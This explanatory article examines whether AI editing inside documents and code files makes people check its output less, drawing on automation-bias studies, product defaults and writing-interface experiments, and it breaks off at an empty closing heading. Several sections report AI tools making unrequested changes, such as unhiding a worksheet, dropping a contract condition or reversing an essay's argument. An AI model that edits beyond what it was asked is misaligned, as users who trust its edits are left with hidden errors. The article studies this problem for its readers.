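# Whether in-place AI editing makes people check the output less

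## What in-place editing is and how scrutiny is measured

In-place AI editing means having an AI model write directly into the document or code file a person is working on, where the person can keep, change or remove the result. In the older arrangement, chat-and-copy, the model answers in a separate panel or browser tab and the user copies the text over. Word processors and code editors now offer both. Models still produce false statements and faulty code, and in ordinary use the user has the last chance to catch these errors. Whether in-place editing makes the user less likely to catch them is mostly a question about human behaviour. Older research on automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for information oneself, addresses a related question.

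### How AI text gets into a document

For example, a manager might be writing a letter to a hospital board about a clinic where waiting times fell by 14% in a year. An AI model swaps the digits and writes "Waiting times at the clinic fell by 41% in the first year". That sentence can get into the letter in four ways.

In chat-and-copy, the manager sees the edit in a reply next to the letter, often within a complete revised version. The letter stays as it was unless the manager deliberately copies and pastes the edit or retypes it. In *Beyond the Chat*, Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023) pointed out that users given a full revised draft have to work out what the model changed. They asked 64 professionals in the United States what they did with such drafts. Most (86%) worked the model's suggestions into their own text by hand, but 17% copied the new version whole, so chat-and-copy does not guarantee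 close reading.

The second way is autocomplete, which shows a suggested continuation at the cursor, usually in grey. When the manager types "Waiting times at the clinic fell by", the program shows "41% in the first year" after it. Pressing a key, normally Tab, inserts the words. If the manager keeps typing instead, they disappear.

A suggested edit is a marked change to existing text. When the manager asks for a more formal paragraph in the letter, the rewrite comes back with the correct figure, "14%", struck out and "41%" beside it in another colour. The original wording stands unless the manager accepts the change, and dismissing it clears the marks. InkSync, the research editor that Laban and colleagues built around OpenAI's GPT-4, works this way, underlining each proposed change until the user decides. It also has an "Accept All" button for edits that come out of its chat. In the team's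 studies, a single request brought up to 14 of these edits, so a user can still accept a whole batch without reading it.

The last kind is the pre-filled draft, a complete text placed where the user would otherwise write their own. The manager opens a reply to the board and the letter is already written, with the wrong figure in the third paragraph. The manager has to press send but doesn't have to approve each sentence, so the figure stays unless the manager changes it.

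Another form has spread with AI agents, programs in which a model carries out several steps of a task by itself. An agent can rewrite the file directly. Some products then display a diff, a view of what the agent added and removed, with buttons to keep or undo each change. Others show only the finished text. Either way, the agent's edits are already in the file and stay there unless the user undoes them.

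Direct rewriting is easy to confuse with a suggested edit because both can show red and green text with two buttons beside it. If the user leaves without clicking either button, a suggested edit keeps the old text, whereas a direct rewrite has already replaced it with the model's.

### What current products do by default

Microsoft and Google, which make two of the most widely used word processors, have taken different approaches. In Word, Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, rewrites text directly by default for customers with a Microsoft 365 Copilot or Premium subscription, according to Microsoft's *Copilot's agentic capabilities in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint are generally available* (2026). In the same announcement, of 22 April 2026, Microsoft lists easier previewing of changes among its planned improvements. Users can review and reverse everything Copilot does and can turn direct editing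 off, according to Microsoft's roadmap entry *RM557673* (2026).

Whether a Word user gets a diff depends on Track Changes, the feature that marks revisions. According to Microsoft's help page *Edit with Copilot in Word*, Copilot's changes appear as tracked changes if the user has the feature on. In shared documents, when Copilot draws on Work IQ, Microsoft's system for using a person's work files and messages, it instead previews its changes in the chat and waits for the user to confirm them. The same undated page says that Copilot cannot turn tracking on. That is probably out of date, since Hendrich (2026), in *Copilot in Word*, introduced this ability as a preview in April, and Microsoft's *MC1384426* (2026), a notice to administrators, put the general release in June and July. Microsoft describes the changes as "visible by default", which could mean that Copilot always tracks its edits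 or only that it shows them once tracking is on. One of the company's example prompts begins by telling Copilot to turn on Track Changes, which would be unnecessary if Copilot always tracked its edits.

Google Docs keeps the existing text in place until the user acts on the suggestions its Gemini assistant puts into the document. The user can accept them one at a time, or accept or reject them all at once, according to Google's *Write & edit with Gemini in Docs*. Collaborators cannot see the edits until the user approves them, according to Google (2026). Gemini in Docs can also produce fully formatted first drafts from a prompt, drawing on the user's files, emails and chats. In Gmail, an assistant view of the mailbox called AI Inbox now offers pre-filled drafts, which Google said users can "review and respond" to within seconds. The Next Web (2026) reported in May that AI Inbox was expanding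 from the most expensive subscription to the two cheaper paid tiers.

Code editors mostly handle autocomplete the same way. In Microsoft's VS Code with GitHub Copilot, and in Cursor, an editor built around AI, the suggestion appears as dimmed text. Tab accepts it, and Escape or further typing dismisses it, according to VS Code and Cursor's *Tab completion*. Both editors also let the user accept a suggestion one word at a time.

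VS Code marks its Copilot agent's edits as pending and offers Keep and Undo for each change, each file or the whole set. But according to VS Code's *Review and revert agent changes*, the agent has already saved those edits to disk, a test run will use them, and Keep only clears the pending mark. (An earlier VS Code tutorial, *Reviewing and controlling agent changes*, said that nothing was saved until the user accepted it.) The pending list also leaves out any change the agent makes through a terminal command or a script. When the user runs Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's Codex as the agent in VS Code, there is no Keep or Undo, only a diff of changes already saved.

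Cursor's agent also edits files before the user reviews the changes. The editor then highlights what changed and offers buttons to accept or reject it, as a Cursor staff member explained in a 2026 forum thread, *Cursor keeps forcing auto-accept when in agent mode*. Since version 3, a pop-up has invited users to "Enable auto-keep". Clicking it turns off the highlighting, according to a reply in another thread, *Cursor no longer highlights modified files*, and later changes go in "with no review UI", according to a reply in *How to disable auto-keep*. Auto-keep is off by default, but some people in these threads had turned it on by accident or didn't know why their buttons had disappeared. Others had lost the buttons to a bug that hid the review panel whenever they clicked in the chat.

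Cursor also has a newer Agents Window, and a reply in the forum thread *Bring back per-change Apply + inline diff review* acknowledged that the usual routine there is now to review a whole session at the end instead of approving each change. Forum answers are weaker evidence than documentation, and these conflict on whether a setting called Auto-Run can make the agent ask before it edits a file. They agree that the agent ordinarily writes to the file before the user has seen the change.

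"In-place editing" covers both products that insert AI text only if the user accepts it and products that keep AI text unless the user removes it. A finding about grey autocomplete text may therefore not apply to an agent that has already saved its work.

### Measuring scrutiny

Scrutiny means reading, judging and checking AI output before keeping it. Researchers can't observe the judging directly, so they measure proxies for it.

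One measure is visual attention. An eye tracker records where on the screen a person looks and for how long, so it can show whether the manager looked at "41%", but not whether the manager compared the figure with anything. Time is easier to record, because the software can log the interval between when a suggestion appears and the keypress that accepts it. If a user accepts a long paragraph after 300 milliseconds, that is good evidence that they didn't read it. A long interval is harder to interpret, since the user may have been reading carefully or doing something else. Times are also hard to compare across interfaces, because the time recorded for chat-and-copy includes selecting and pasting, so a user can take longer there without checking any more.

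External checks are steps that take the user outside the AI's text, such as opening the clinic's records, searching the web or, for code, running the program. In VS Code's guide to autocomplete, readers run a small summing function on three lists of numbers, one of them empty, and compare the results with the correct totals. About 60% of the professionals surveyed by Laban and colleagues reported using an outside tool, such as a search engine, to verify what a model had added, though people may check less often than they recall. Counting external checks also leaves out users who know the subject well enough to spot an error just by reading.

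The measure closest to the question is the catch rate, the share of wrong suggestions that the user rejects or corrects. To calculate it, researchers need to know which suggestions were wrong, so they either plant errors in the AI's output or grade all the output afterwards. Planting errors gives every participant the same mistakes to find, but these may be easier or harder to notice than the ones a model makes by itself.

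Researchers can instead count the errors left in the final text. Laban and colleagues did this for 200 documents from their first study and found minor factual errors in 28% and major ones in 12%. This is the number that matters to a reader of the document, but as a measure of scrutiny it is confounded, because it depends on both how many errors the model made and how many the person caught. A careful user who removes sixteen of twenty errors from a letter leaves four, the same number as a careless user who starts with four and removes none.

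### Why acceptance is not scrutiny

Acceptance rate is the share of suggestions shown that the user accepts, whether right or wrong. Companies that sell AI assistants can easily measure it, and it is common in research on code assistants. A high rate doesn't necessarily mean that users are careless. Suppose two people each see the same 100 suggestions, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and each accepts 70. One may have accepted none of the wrong suggestions and the other all 20.

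| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | 70 | 70 |
| Right suggestions accepted (of 80) | 62 | 54 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted (of 20) | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong suggestions rejected | 12 | 4 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 20% |
| Wrong share of what the user kept | 11% | 23% |

Both users have an acceptance rate of 70%, but user A caught three times as many errors as user B, whose document has twice as many left in it. User B did worse than chance, since rejecting 30 of the 100 suggestions at random would catch, on average, 6 of the 20 wrong ones, a catch rate of 30%.

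The catch rate can also mislead when reported alone, because a user who rejects every suggestion scores 100% but gets no benefit from the tool. Reporting how many correct suggestions each user rejected fixes this. User A rejected 18 of the 80 correct suggestions and user B rejected 26, so user A was better at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones, not just more distrustful of the AI.

Acceptance logs also omit what the user does after accepting a suggestion. A programmer may accept a suggestion because it is nearly right and fix it a minute later, so the log shows an acceptance even though the programmer caught the error. With agents, the logs can instead suggest more checking than took place. VS Code counts a pending edit as kept as soon as the user stages the file (selects it for the next saved version of the project), so "kept" can include edits that nobody opened. When Cursor's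 auto-keep is on, there is no decision to log.

### Three comparisons

Studies of in-place editing also differ in what they compare it with, and the results answer different questions.

Some studies compare in-place editing with no AI at all. If the assisted letters contain more wrong figures, the reason may be that the model supplied them, since a manager working alone would never have had "41%" on the screen to miss. Such a study can show that AI assistance carries a risk, but it provides little evidence about where the text should appear.

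Other studies compare two in-place designs, such as grey autocomplete and marked edits, or the same suggestion with and without a warning. Their results help a designer who has already decided to put AI output in the document, but they don't show whether users would have checked the text more if it had appeared in a chat panel.

To answer the question directly, a study must compare in-place editing with chat-and-copy, using the same model, the same task and preferably the same errors for both. The first InkSync experiment includes this comparison, as well as comparisons with no AI and between in-place tools. Laban and colleagues had people spend five minutes customising a travel agency's sales email, and analysed data from 52 participants, each of whom used three of six interfaces. One interface had no AI. Another had a chat panel that could only reply in words, to imitate ChatGPT in a separate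 browser tab. In a third, the chat panel could also place edits in the email for the user to accept or dismiss. The remaining three offered other in-place tools or all of them together.

The relevant comparison is between the two chat panels, but even these are not perfectly matched, because the researchers had to instruct the model differently for each. A model that answers in conversation may return a whole new draft, while one that proposes edits returns small pieces, so the text differs as well as its location. The team scored how many typos and informal phrases from the original email remained at the end, and how many personalised recommendations the user had added. These scores measure how well people finished the task rather than how closely they checked the output, so they would not show whether a participant had accepted a confident recommendation for a restaurant that does not exist.

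## Why editing in place might lower or raise scrutiny

Psychologists studied how closely people check automated help long before language models existed, mostly in simulated cockpits and control rooms. Their results suggest that people will miss errors in AI text wherever it appears. It is less clear that they will miss more when the AI edits the document directly, because in-place editing makes some kinds of checking easier and gives people reasons to skip others.

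### Automation bias and complacency

The best-known experiment is in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), and Skitka also described it in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed buttons when a gauge went into its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half also had an automated monitor that signalled when to respond and what to press. The researchers had told this group that the monitor was sometimes wrong but that the gauges and map never were.

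The monitor stayed silent on six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, while students without one missed 0.18. Students with the monitor also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Over all 100 events, they still did better than the unaided group, with about 89 correct responses against 84.

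An omission error is missing a problem because the aid didn't mention it. A commission error is following a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. The manager writing to the hospital board could make either. If the manager asks the AI to proofread the letter and it overlooks a wrong date, assuming the date is right because the AI didn't flag it is an omission error. Accepting "41%" without checking the clinic's records, which are a click away, is a commission error. The catch rate counts only the wrong suggestions a user stops, so it doesn't measure omission errors.

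Complacency is a related problem, in which people stop monitoring an automated system closely enough. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that complacency arises when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't cure it. They argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both.

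They also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. A second experiment by Skitka is a partial exception. Students who had learned about the two kinds of error followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training. However, they missed silent events just as often. Giving the student a co-pilot made no difference to either kind of error.

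Writing is like the flight task in that composing the next sentence competes with checking the last one. But a gauge in the experiment went back to normal after ten seconds, while the manager can reread the letter as often as they like.

### Wrong advice in mammography

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for findings in breast images. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

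| Experience | Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, misread more than half of the 12 images that the system got wrong, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). It is hard to tell how large the drop in accuracy would be in practice. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging noted that the radiologists never rated images without the system, so some of the 12 may have been difficult anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that real systems make far fewer than 12 errors in 40 images and that no patient's care depended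 on the answers.

The study also tested advice rather than editing. The radiologists saw a suggestion and then gave their own rating, which is closer to reading a chat reply than to finding a form already filled in. The study therefore shows that people can make a great many commission errors without in-place editing. The adviser may not need to be a machine either. Sánchez described an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

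Results may be worse when the system acts instead of advising. A NASA presentation on automation failures states that, as a general rule, more automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails, partly because the operator has lost track of the situation. If that rule applies here, an agent that rewrites a letter is riskier than a chat panel that proposes wording. But the rule comes from people supervising machines, and a manager who wrote most of the letter may still know its contents well.

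### Reasons to expect less checking

People tend to stick with whatever happens if they do nothing. Employers who enrol staff in a pension plan automatically, for example, get many more members than employers who ask staff to sign up. With a pre-filled draft or an agent's direct rewrite, "41%" goes to the board unless the manager changes it. With autocomplete and suggested edits, doing nothing keeps the manager's own words, so the default should protect against the AI's errors. But defaults can affect what stays in a document without affecting how carefully anyone reads it, since a manager might notice an odd figure and still not bother to undo it.

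A different weakness of autocomplete is that pressing Tab inserts a whole sentence whether or not anyone has read it. Someone who retypes the sentence from a chat panel has to go through it word by word and may well stop at "41%". This favours chat only for people who retype, because pasting doesn't require reading either. Some of the professionals surveyed for *Beyond the Chat* pasted in whole drafts.

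Readers may also mistake good prose for accurate prose. Sánchez thought it plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly. A model writes just as fluently in a chat panel, so fluency alone is no reason to expect a difference between interfaces. But placement could strengthen the effect of fluency. In the letter, the model's sentence appears in the same font among sentences the manager wrote and knows to be right. The edit may also leave out remarks that a chat reply would include, such as a warning that the model was unsure of the figure.

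Text in a document is easy to change later, and some writers say this can become their excuse for not checking it now. Pasting from a chat panel is a separate step in which users add the model's text to their own, and they may read it then. With in-place editing, the last such step may be pressing send, and by then users may have forgotten which sentences the model wrote.

### Reasons to expect more checking

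A diff can show the manager that "14%" has become "41%" and that nothing else in the paragraph has changed. If a chat reply contained a whole new draft, the manager would have to compare the two texts to find that change. This advantage depends on the edit being small. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, had three experienced developers compare 100 pairs of working bug fixes. In 94.8% of the pairs where the developers reached a majority view, they found the fix with less unnecessary editing easier to review. They were judging effort and were not looking for planted errors.

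*Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) tested whether AI reviewers are more likely to miss a change in meaning when it is part of a larger rewrite. The study altered the strength of one claim in each of 80 passages, such as changing "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent". Four models compared each altered passage with the original and judged whether the meaning was the same. They repeated the comparison after one of the four had reworded everything except the altered sentence. The rate of wrong approvals rose by 23 to 60 percentage points, depending on the judge. One model rejected a change from "often" to "always" when it was the only edit, but approved it inside the rewrite and called it minor. People may not behave like these models, and most of the 24 rewrites examined more closely seemed to contain other shifts in meaning. But human reviewers face much the same problem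 when nearly every line of a diff is coloured.

Marks can also draw attention away from whatever is unmarked. Sánchez described a study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service, who saw the same cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to flag, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Similarly, a manager who reads only the coloured words could miss an error in the rest of the letter.

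In-place editing also keeps the surrounding text in view. If the next sentence of the letter says that the average wait fell from 50 days to 43, a reader can see that 41% must be wrong. In a chat reply that shows only the new sentence, the reader can't see the contradiction. The surrounding text doesn't help if nothing in the letter contradicts the error.

Small suggestions are quick to read, which should make people more willing to judge them. Sánchez proposed that the effort of checking might explain why AI has helped doctors more with images than with written cases. AI that points to a spot on an image has helped doctors detect more cancers and polyps, and they can check it by looking at the spot. In a trial of 50 physicians working through written cases, access to GPT-4 barely changed their scores (76% with it, 74% without), although the model scored 92% by itself. Checking a written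 diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The trial did not test this explanation, but the explanation suggests a limit for autocomplete, because a four-word suggestion takes a second to read but a figure in it may take several minutes to verify.

### When a check is worth making

A simple model puts these reasons on one scale. A user who weighs costs against benefits checks a suggestion when

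p × d × L > c

where p is the chance, as the user sees it, that the suggestion is wrong, d is the chance that a check would find the error, L is the cost of missing it and c is the cost of checking. L and c need the same unit, such as minutes of the user's time.

Suppose a check takes half a minute (c) and finds 60% of errors (d), and a missed error takes ten minutes to fix (L). If the user thinks one suggestion in ten is wrong, they can expect a check to save 0.10 × 0.6 × 10 = 0.6 minutes, more than the half minute it takes. At one in twenty, it saves only 0.3 minutes and isn't worth making. The break-even error rate is c / (d × L), or about 8.3%. A user who sees the model get most things right can therefore stop checking without being lazy or irrational.

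Interfaces can change all four terms. A clear diff might cut c from 30 seconds to 12, which lowers the break-even point to 3.3% and makes checking worthwhile even at one error in twenty. A diff that takes two minutes to read raises it to 33%. Easy undo and the expectation of a later revision reduce L. If the manager expects to lose five minutes to an error instead of ten, and checking still takes 30 seconds, the break-even point doubles to about 17%.

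Context raises d for errors that clash with the rest of the letter. But if a figure can be verified only against the clinic's records, rereading the letter might have a d of 0.1. A half-minute reread is then worthwhile only if the user expects at least half of such figures to be wrong. Opening the records might find every error but take three minutes, which is worthwhile if the user expects more than 30% to be wrong. An interface that links the figure to its source could shorten this check, but displaying the sentence more clearly would not.

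Appearances can affect the user's estimate of p more than any other term. Fluent prose and a run of good suggestions lower the estimate, and a visible label on AI text might raise it, but none of these changes the model's actual error rate.

L is also the user's own estimate. If the wrong figure leads the board to make a poor decision, that harm counts toward L only as far as the manager expects to suffer for it or cares about it. A writer can therefore have good reason to skip a check even when skipping it hurts the reader.

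The model describes when checking is worthwhile, but people don't always check then. Students in Skitka's study thought that about 18% of the monitor's instructions were wrong, three times the true rate, and could check one by glancing at a gauge. They still followed about two-thirds of the wrong ones. A glance may have taken more effort than it seems while they were steering with a joystick. Or they may never have considered checking. Students who said the monitor let them off-load responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). A user who has handed over the job in this way isn't weighing p against c, so making checks easier may not change their behavior much.

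### How often models change what they should leave alone

Whether a user's estimate of p is reasonable depends on the model's actual error rate. Unrequested changes are only some of those errors, but they matter most for in-place editing because the user has no reason to look for them.

The most recent figures for small edits come from *The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026), which tested three AI products on 170 tasks in spreadsheets, presentations and text documents. On the 50 easiest tasks, such as correcting one value, OpenAI's Codex made every requested change correctly, but in eight files (16%) it also made a hidden worksheet visible. On harder tasks that involved ordinary business editing, Codex got the requested content completely right in 49 files, but five of those (10%) failed another check. For WorkBuddy, another of the products, eight of the 45 files with correct content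 (18%) failed another check. All three products failed at least one requirement on each of the 50 hardest tasks, which involved coordinated changes to three files. These results come from automatic checks, which may have rejected some files that a person would accept.

Some of the errors would be very hard to see. WorkBuddy changed a deadline to 30 days after acceptance, as requested, but dropped the condition that the invoice had to comply with the rules. In a spreadsheet, it reportedly replaced a formula for an average with its current value, so the page would look correct until somebody changed the data.

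Code models often edit much more than they need to. Zhu and colleagues put one or two tiny bugs into each of 400 short Python functions and asked models to fix them. One function needed only one line changed, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 removed five lines and added 60. Across all the models, working fixes changed the code by about 0.195 more than necessary, on a scale where 1 means replacing everything. Asking the models to keep as much of the original as possible reduced this to 0.131 and slightly increased the number of working fixes. Because these fixes passed the tests, the extra edits are more a burden on the reviewer than errors.

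In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave 86 student essays on self-driving cars to three small models from 2025. Even when asked for minimal or grammar-only edits, the models changed the essays' meaning more than the students' own revisions had. One student had argued that America might not be ready for the cars "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". After a grammar edit by Anthropic's Claude Haiku, the sentence said "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the reason but keeps the conclusion. However, the researchers also gave the models an expert's comments on how to improve each essay, which may have led to larger changes. They measured change in meaning as a numerical distance between texts, so the results don't show what share of essays ended up saying something different.

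Errors can also accumulate. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models by having them make a substantial change to a document and then reverse it, such as splitting a set of accounts into separate files and merging them again. A perfect model would return the original. The three best models had lost 3% to 6% of the content after one such round trip and about 25% after ten. Most of the damage came from occasional large failures, which lost at least a tenth of the score in a single round trip. Between 6.5% and 14% of the best models' runs had such a failure in the first round trip. These tasks required much larger changes than polishing a letter does, and models have improved quickly, with OpenAI's scores on the full test rising from 14.7% to 71.5% in 16 months. But judging a model by experience could still mislead people, since several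 perfect edits in a row may come just before a ruined one, as happened to the radiologists who saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one.

The Office figures are above the break-even point of 8.3%, but this doesn't mean users should check every edit, because the figures are rates per file and one request can produce many edits. If a request produces 14 edits and there is a 16% chance that one of them is bad, the chance for each edit is only about 1%. With the same values for d and L as before, checking the whole batch is worth about one minute, but checking each edit for half a minute would take seven. This may be part of the appeal of "Accept All". Checking is worth much more time if the mistake is serious, as it would be if the worksheet that became visible contained salaries.

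### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these explanations predict that people will miss more errors in the document, but they differ on which errors and under what conditions.

| Explanation | What to compare | Result if it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The same marked rewrite, where doing nothing keeps either the old text or the new | More errors survive when the new text stays |
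| Retyping | Chat replies that users can paste, and replies they must retype | Retyping catches more errors, and pasting does no better than Tab |
| Fluency | The same error in polished and in clumsy prose | People miss more in polished prose, in the chat panel as well as the document |
| Editing later | Edits that users can revise afterwards, and edits that are final once accepted | People check more before accepting final edits |
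| Diff | The same wrong change alone and among many others, with and without marks | Marks help most when the change is alone, and not at all with errors outside them |
| Context | Errors that contradict the document, and errors that only an outside source reveals | Seeing the whole document helps only with contradictions |
| Complacency | The same error early on and after many good suggestions, with and without a competing task | People miss more after a good run or when busy, wherever the text appears |

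It also matters whether errors are counted when writers accept the edits or in the finished letter. If writers who put off checking do come back to it, in-place editing will lead them to accept more errors, but the finished letter won't contain more. If they don't come back, both counts will rise.

The choice of planted errors could even reverse an experiment's result. In-place editing may help people notice a figure that contradicts the next paragraph while making them less likely to look up a figure that nothing on the page contradicts. People could therefore catch more errors in the document than in the chat panel if every planted error contradicts nearby text, but fewer if every error has to be looked up.

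## Experiments that compare writing interfaces

Most experiments that compare AI writing interfaces ask participants about effort, control or authorship, and don't count the errors that people let through. The main exception is the first InkSync experiment, in which Laban and colleagues checked the finished emails for factual errors. They ran it in 2023 with GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and people may check their output less as a result, so the error counts may not hold for current products.

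### How InkSync puts edits into a document

When a user types a request for a change in the chat panel, InkSync sends it to GPT-4 with the current document, a set of rules and three short examples. GPT-4 returns a list of edits in JSON, a format that software can read. Each edit contains a passage from the document, its replacement and a label for whether the replacement adds new information. In the hospital letter, one edit might replace "fell by 14%" with "fell by 41%". InkSync discards an edit if the exact words of the old passage aren't in the document.

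It then lines up the two passages word by word with the Levenshtein algorithm, which finds the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other. Deleted words appear in red and struck through, and new words appear in green. Users can see these colours in the text, or switch to a view that only underlines the old wording and shows the change when they hover over it. In the underlined view, a manager who never hovers over "14%" won't see "41%", and "Accept All" would put the wrong figure in the letter.

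Laban and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to break large revisions into small edits, each with enough nearby words to make sense by itself. If two edits overlap, InkSync shows only the newer one, and it drops an edit if the user has since rewritten the words it would replace. These choices make changes easier to see than in many products, so the results apply best to clearly marked suggested edits.

### Six ways to edit the same email

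The travel agency's email was 100 to 250 words long and full of typos and slang. Participants had to make it professional and add suggestions for a particular customer and destination, such as a retired person with limited mobility going to Singapore. Checking facts was not one of their goals.

Besides the plain editor and the chat that could only reply in words, four interfaces could place edits in the email. "Chat with edits" did so from a similar chat panel. "Markers" looked for typos and informal wording in the background and proposed corrections unprompted. "Localised tools" let participants select a passage, then either discuss it with GPT-4 in a comment or pick from three to five alternative wordings. The fourth combined all the in-place tools.

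The team had GPT-4 list possible factual errors in every finished email, then reviewed the list by hand and confirmed about one in five. They counted recommending snails to a family with young children as a minor error, and inviting a customer to swim at Iguazu Falls, where swimming is forbidden, as a major one. Nobody searched for errors that GPT-4 had missed, so the counts are lower bounds.

| Interface | Emails | Personalised recommendations per email | Minor errors | Major errors |
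|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 34 | 2.9 | 9 | 3 |
| Markers | 32 | 1.5 | 7 | 1 |
| Chat in words only | 29 | 4.3 | 6 | 5 |
| Chat with edits | 30 | 5.5 | 15 | 5 |
| Localised tools | 32 | 5.1 | 8 | 5 |
| All in-place tools | 35 | 4.9 | 8 | 3 |

The table covers 192 emails, although 52 people writing three each would have produced only 156. The paper does not explain the difference.

### Did in-document edits let more errors through?

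Of the three interfaces that combined conversation with in-document edits, only one shows a large rise in minor errors over chat in words only. Minor errors rose from 6 in 29 emails with words-only chat to 15 in 30 when the chat could place edits in the email, which suggests that people checked the output less. The localised tools left 8 minor errors in 32 emails, and the full set, which included the same chat, left 8 in 35, both within five percentage points of the rate for words-only chat.

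Chance could explain much of the gap. If the interface made no difference, the probability of a gap this large between the two chats would be about 3% by Fisher's exact test. But this is the widest gap among 15 possible pairs of interfaces, and the widest of 15 gaps will often look unusual. A chi-squared test of all six interfaces together gives about 10%, which is weak evidence that they differ. Both calculations assume that no email had more than one minor error, and ignore that each person wrote several emails.

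Five of the nine extra minor errors were overselling, such as urging the customer not to miss an "unrepeatable adventure". People with no AI also oversold five times in their 34 emails. Someone who keeps a line like that in a sales email may have read it carefully and liked it. People using chat with edits also added more recommendations, so they had more chances to make errors. At the words-only group's error rate, the additional recommendations would account for about two of the nine extra errors.

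If the interface caused the rise in errors, the "Accept All" button could be one reason. About 27% of replies in the chat with edits contained at least two edits, compared with 9% in the comments, so chat users had more chances to accept a batch unread. Errors did not rise with the full set of tools, which had the same button, but people there could spread their work over other tools. Laban and colleagues did not report how often participants used the button.

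It would be just as hasty to conclude from the major errors that placement doesn't matter. Each chat group made five, and even the types were the same: one case of overselling, two suggestions unsuited to the customer and two mistakes about the destination. With about 30 emails in each group, though, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 20 percentage points fewer to 19 more. The team also did not count how many false statements GPT-4 had offered each group, so there is no catch rate to compare. (Their second experiment deliberately produced false suggestions, but gave everyone the chat with edits.)

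The words-only chat also took more work than copying from a chat usually does, because the editor blocked any paste of more than 50 characters to stop participants bringing in text from elsewhere. A participant would have had to retype a 57-character sentence such as "Waiting times at the clinic fell by 41% in the first year", or paste it in pieces. If retyping makes people read more closely, the limit should have reduced errors in the words-only group. With ordinary pasting, that group might have made more errors, which would shrink the gap in minor errors or even reverse it.

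The table shows a larger difference between interfaces with a conversation and those without. There were 18 major errors in the 126 emails written with the four conversational interfaces, and four in the 66 written with the other two. This difference could also be due to chance, but a simple explanation is that people who can ask a model for new material have more of its false claims to catch, wherever the text appears.

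### Speed and preference

Laban and colleagues measured speed by how many characters of each email had changed from the original over time. Editing was slowest with the words-only chat, slower even than with the plain editor, which had no AI. The researchers thought participants were splitting their time between reading the chat and working its ideas into the email by hand. The paste limit must have added to the work. Every interface that could place edits in the email was faster than the plain editor.

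The faster editing did not clearly improve the result. People left an average of 11.6 typos and informal phrases when the chat's edits appeared in the email, compared with 12.8 when the chat replied only in words. They also added about one more recommendation when the edits appeared in the email, but neither difference was statistically significant.

People still strongly preferred the in-place tools. They ranked chat with edits and the full set highest, and the plain editor and words-only chat lowest. On a five-point scale, they rated chat suggestions easier to integrate when the edits appeared in the email (4.3 against 3.2). They also felt more in control (4.3 against 3.9), and as much so as people with no AI, but they left 20 known errors in 30 emails.

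### Chat replies and comments in Word

A later experiment let people paste as much as they liked. In *AnchoredAI*, Lou, Crowley and colleagues (2025) had 22 university students revise essays in Microsoft Word with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model answered in a chat panel for two essays and attached short comments to particular words in two others, about 14 per task. With each interface, students spent up to eight minutes correcting grammar and wording in one essay and up to eight improving the structure of another.

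| | Chat panel | Comments in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Words per paste, correcting wording | 199 | 35 |
| Share of essay changed, correcting wording | 22.5% | 6.8% |
| Words per paste, improving structure | 186 | 69 |
| Mental demand, out of 100 | 52 | 81 |
| "I was in control", out of 5 | 3.5 | 4.1 |

When students were correcting wording, they changed far less of the essay if the feedback appeared as comments than if it came through a chat panel. Lou and colleagues describe the extra changes from chat as a "splatter" into sentences that did not necessarily need revision. One student said that with the chat panel they had read over the revised essay and pasted in all of it, while the comments had made them think about each change. When students were improving structure, they changed similar shares of the essay with both interfaces.

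These results are evidence against the idea that AI in the document always makes people less careful. But because the comments were only advice, students had to type or paste each change themselves, which probably explains much of the extra effort they reported. The comments also averaged 29 words, which leaves little to paste, so smaller pastes do not necessarily mean closer reading. A button that applied each comment with one click could keep the feedback in the text but remove the work that seems to have made students think.

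Lou and colleagues measured editing, effort, control and authorship. They did not record how often GPT-4o gave wrong advice or who rejected it, and they report no grades for the revised essays. *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* (2025) similarly compared a chat panel with AI notes in the margin. Its 26 participants read a document rather than revising one, so they had no edits to accept or reject.

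### A chat panel and a shared editor

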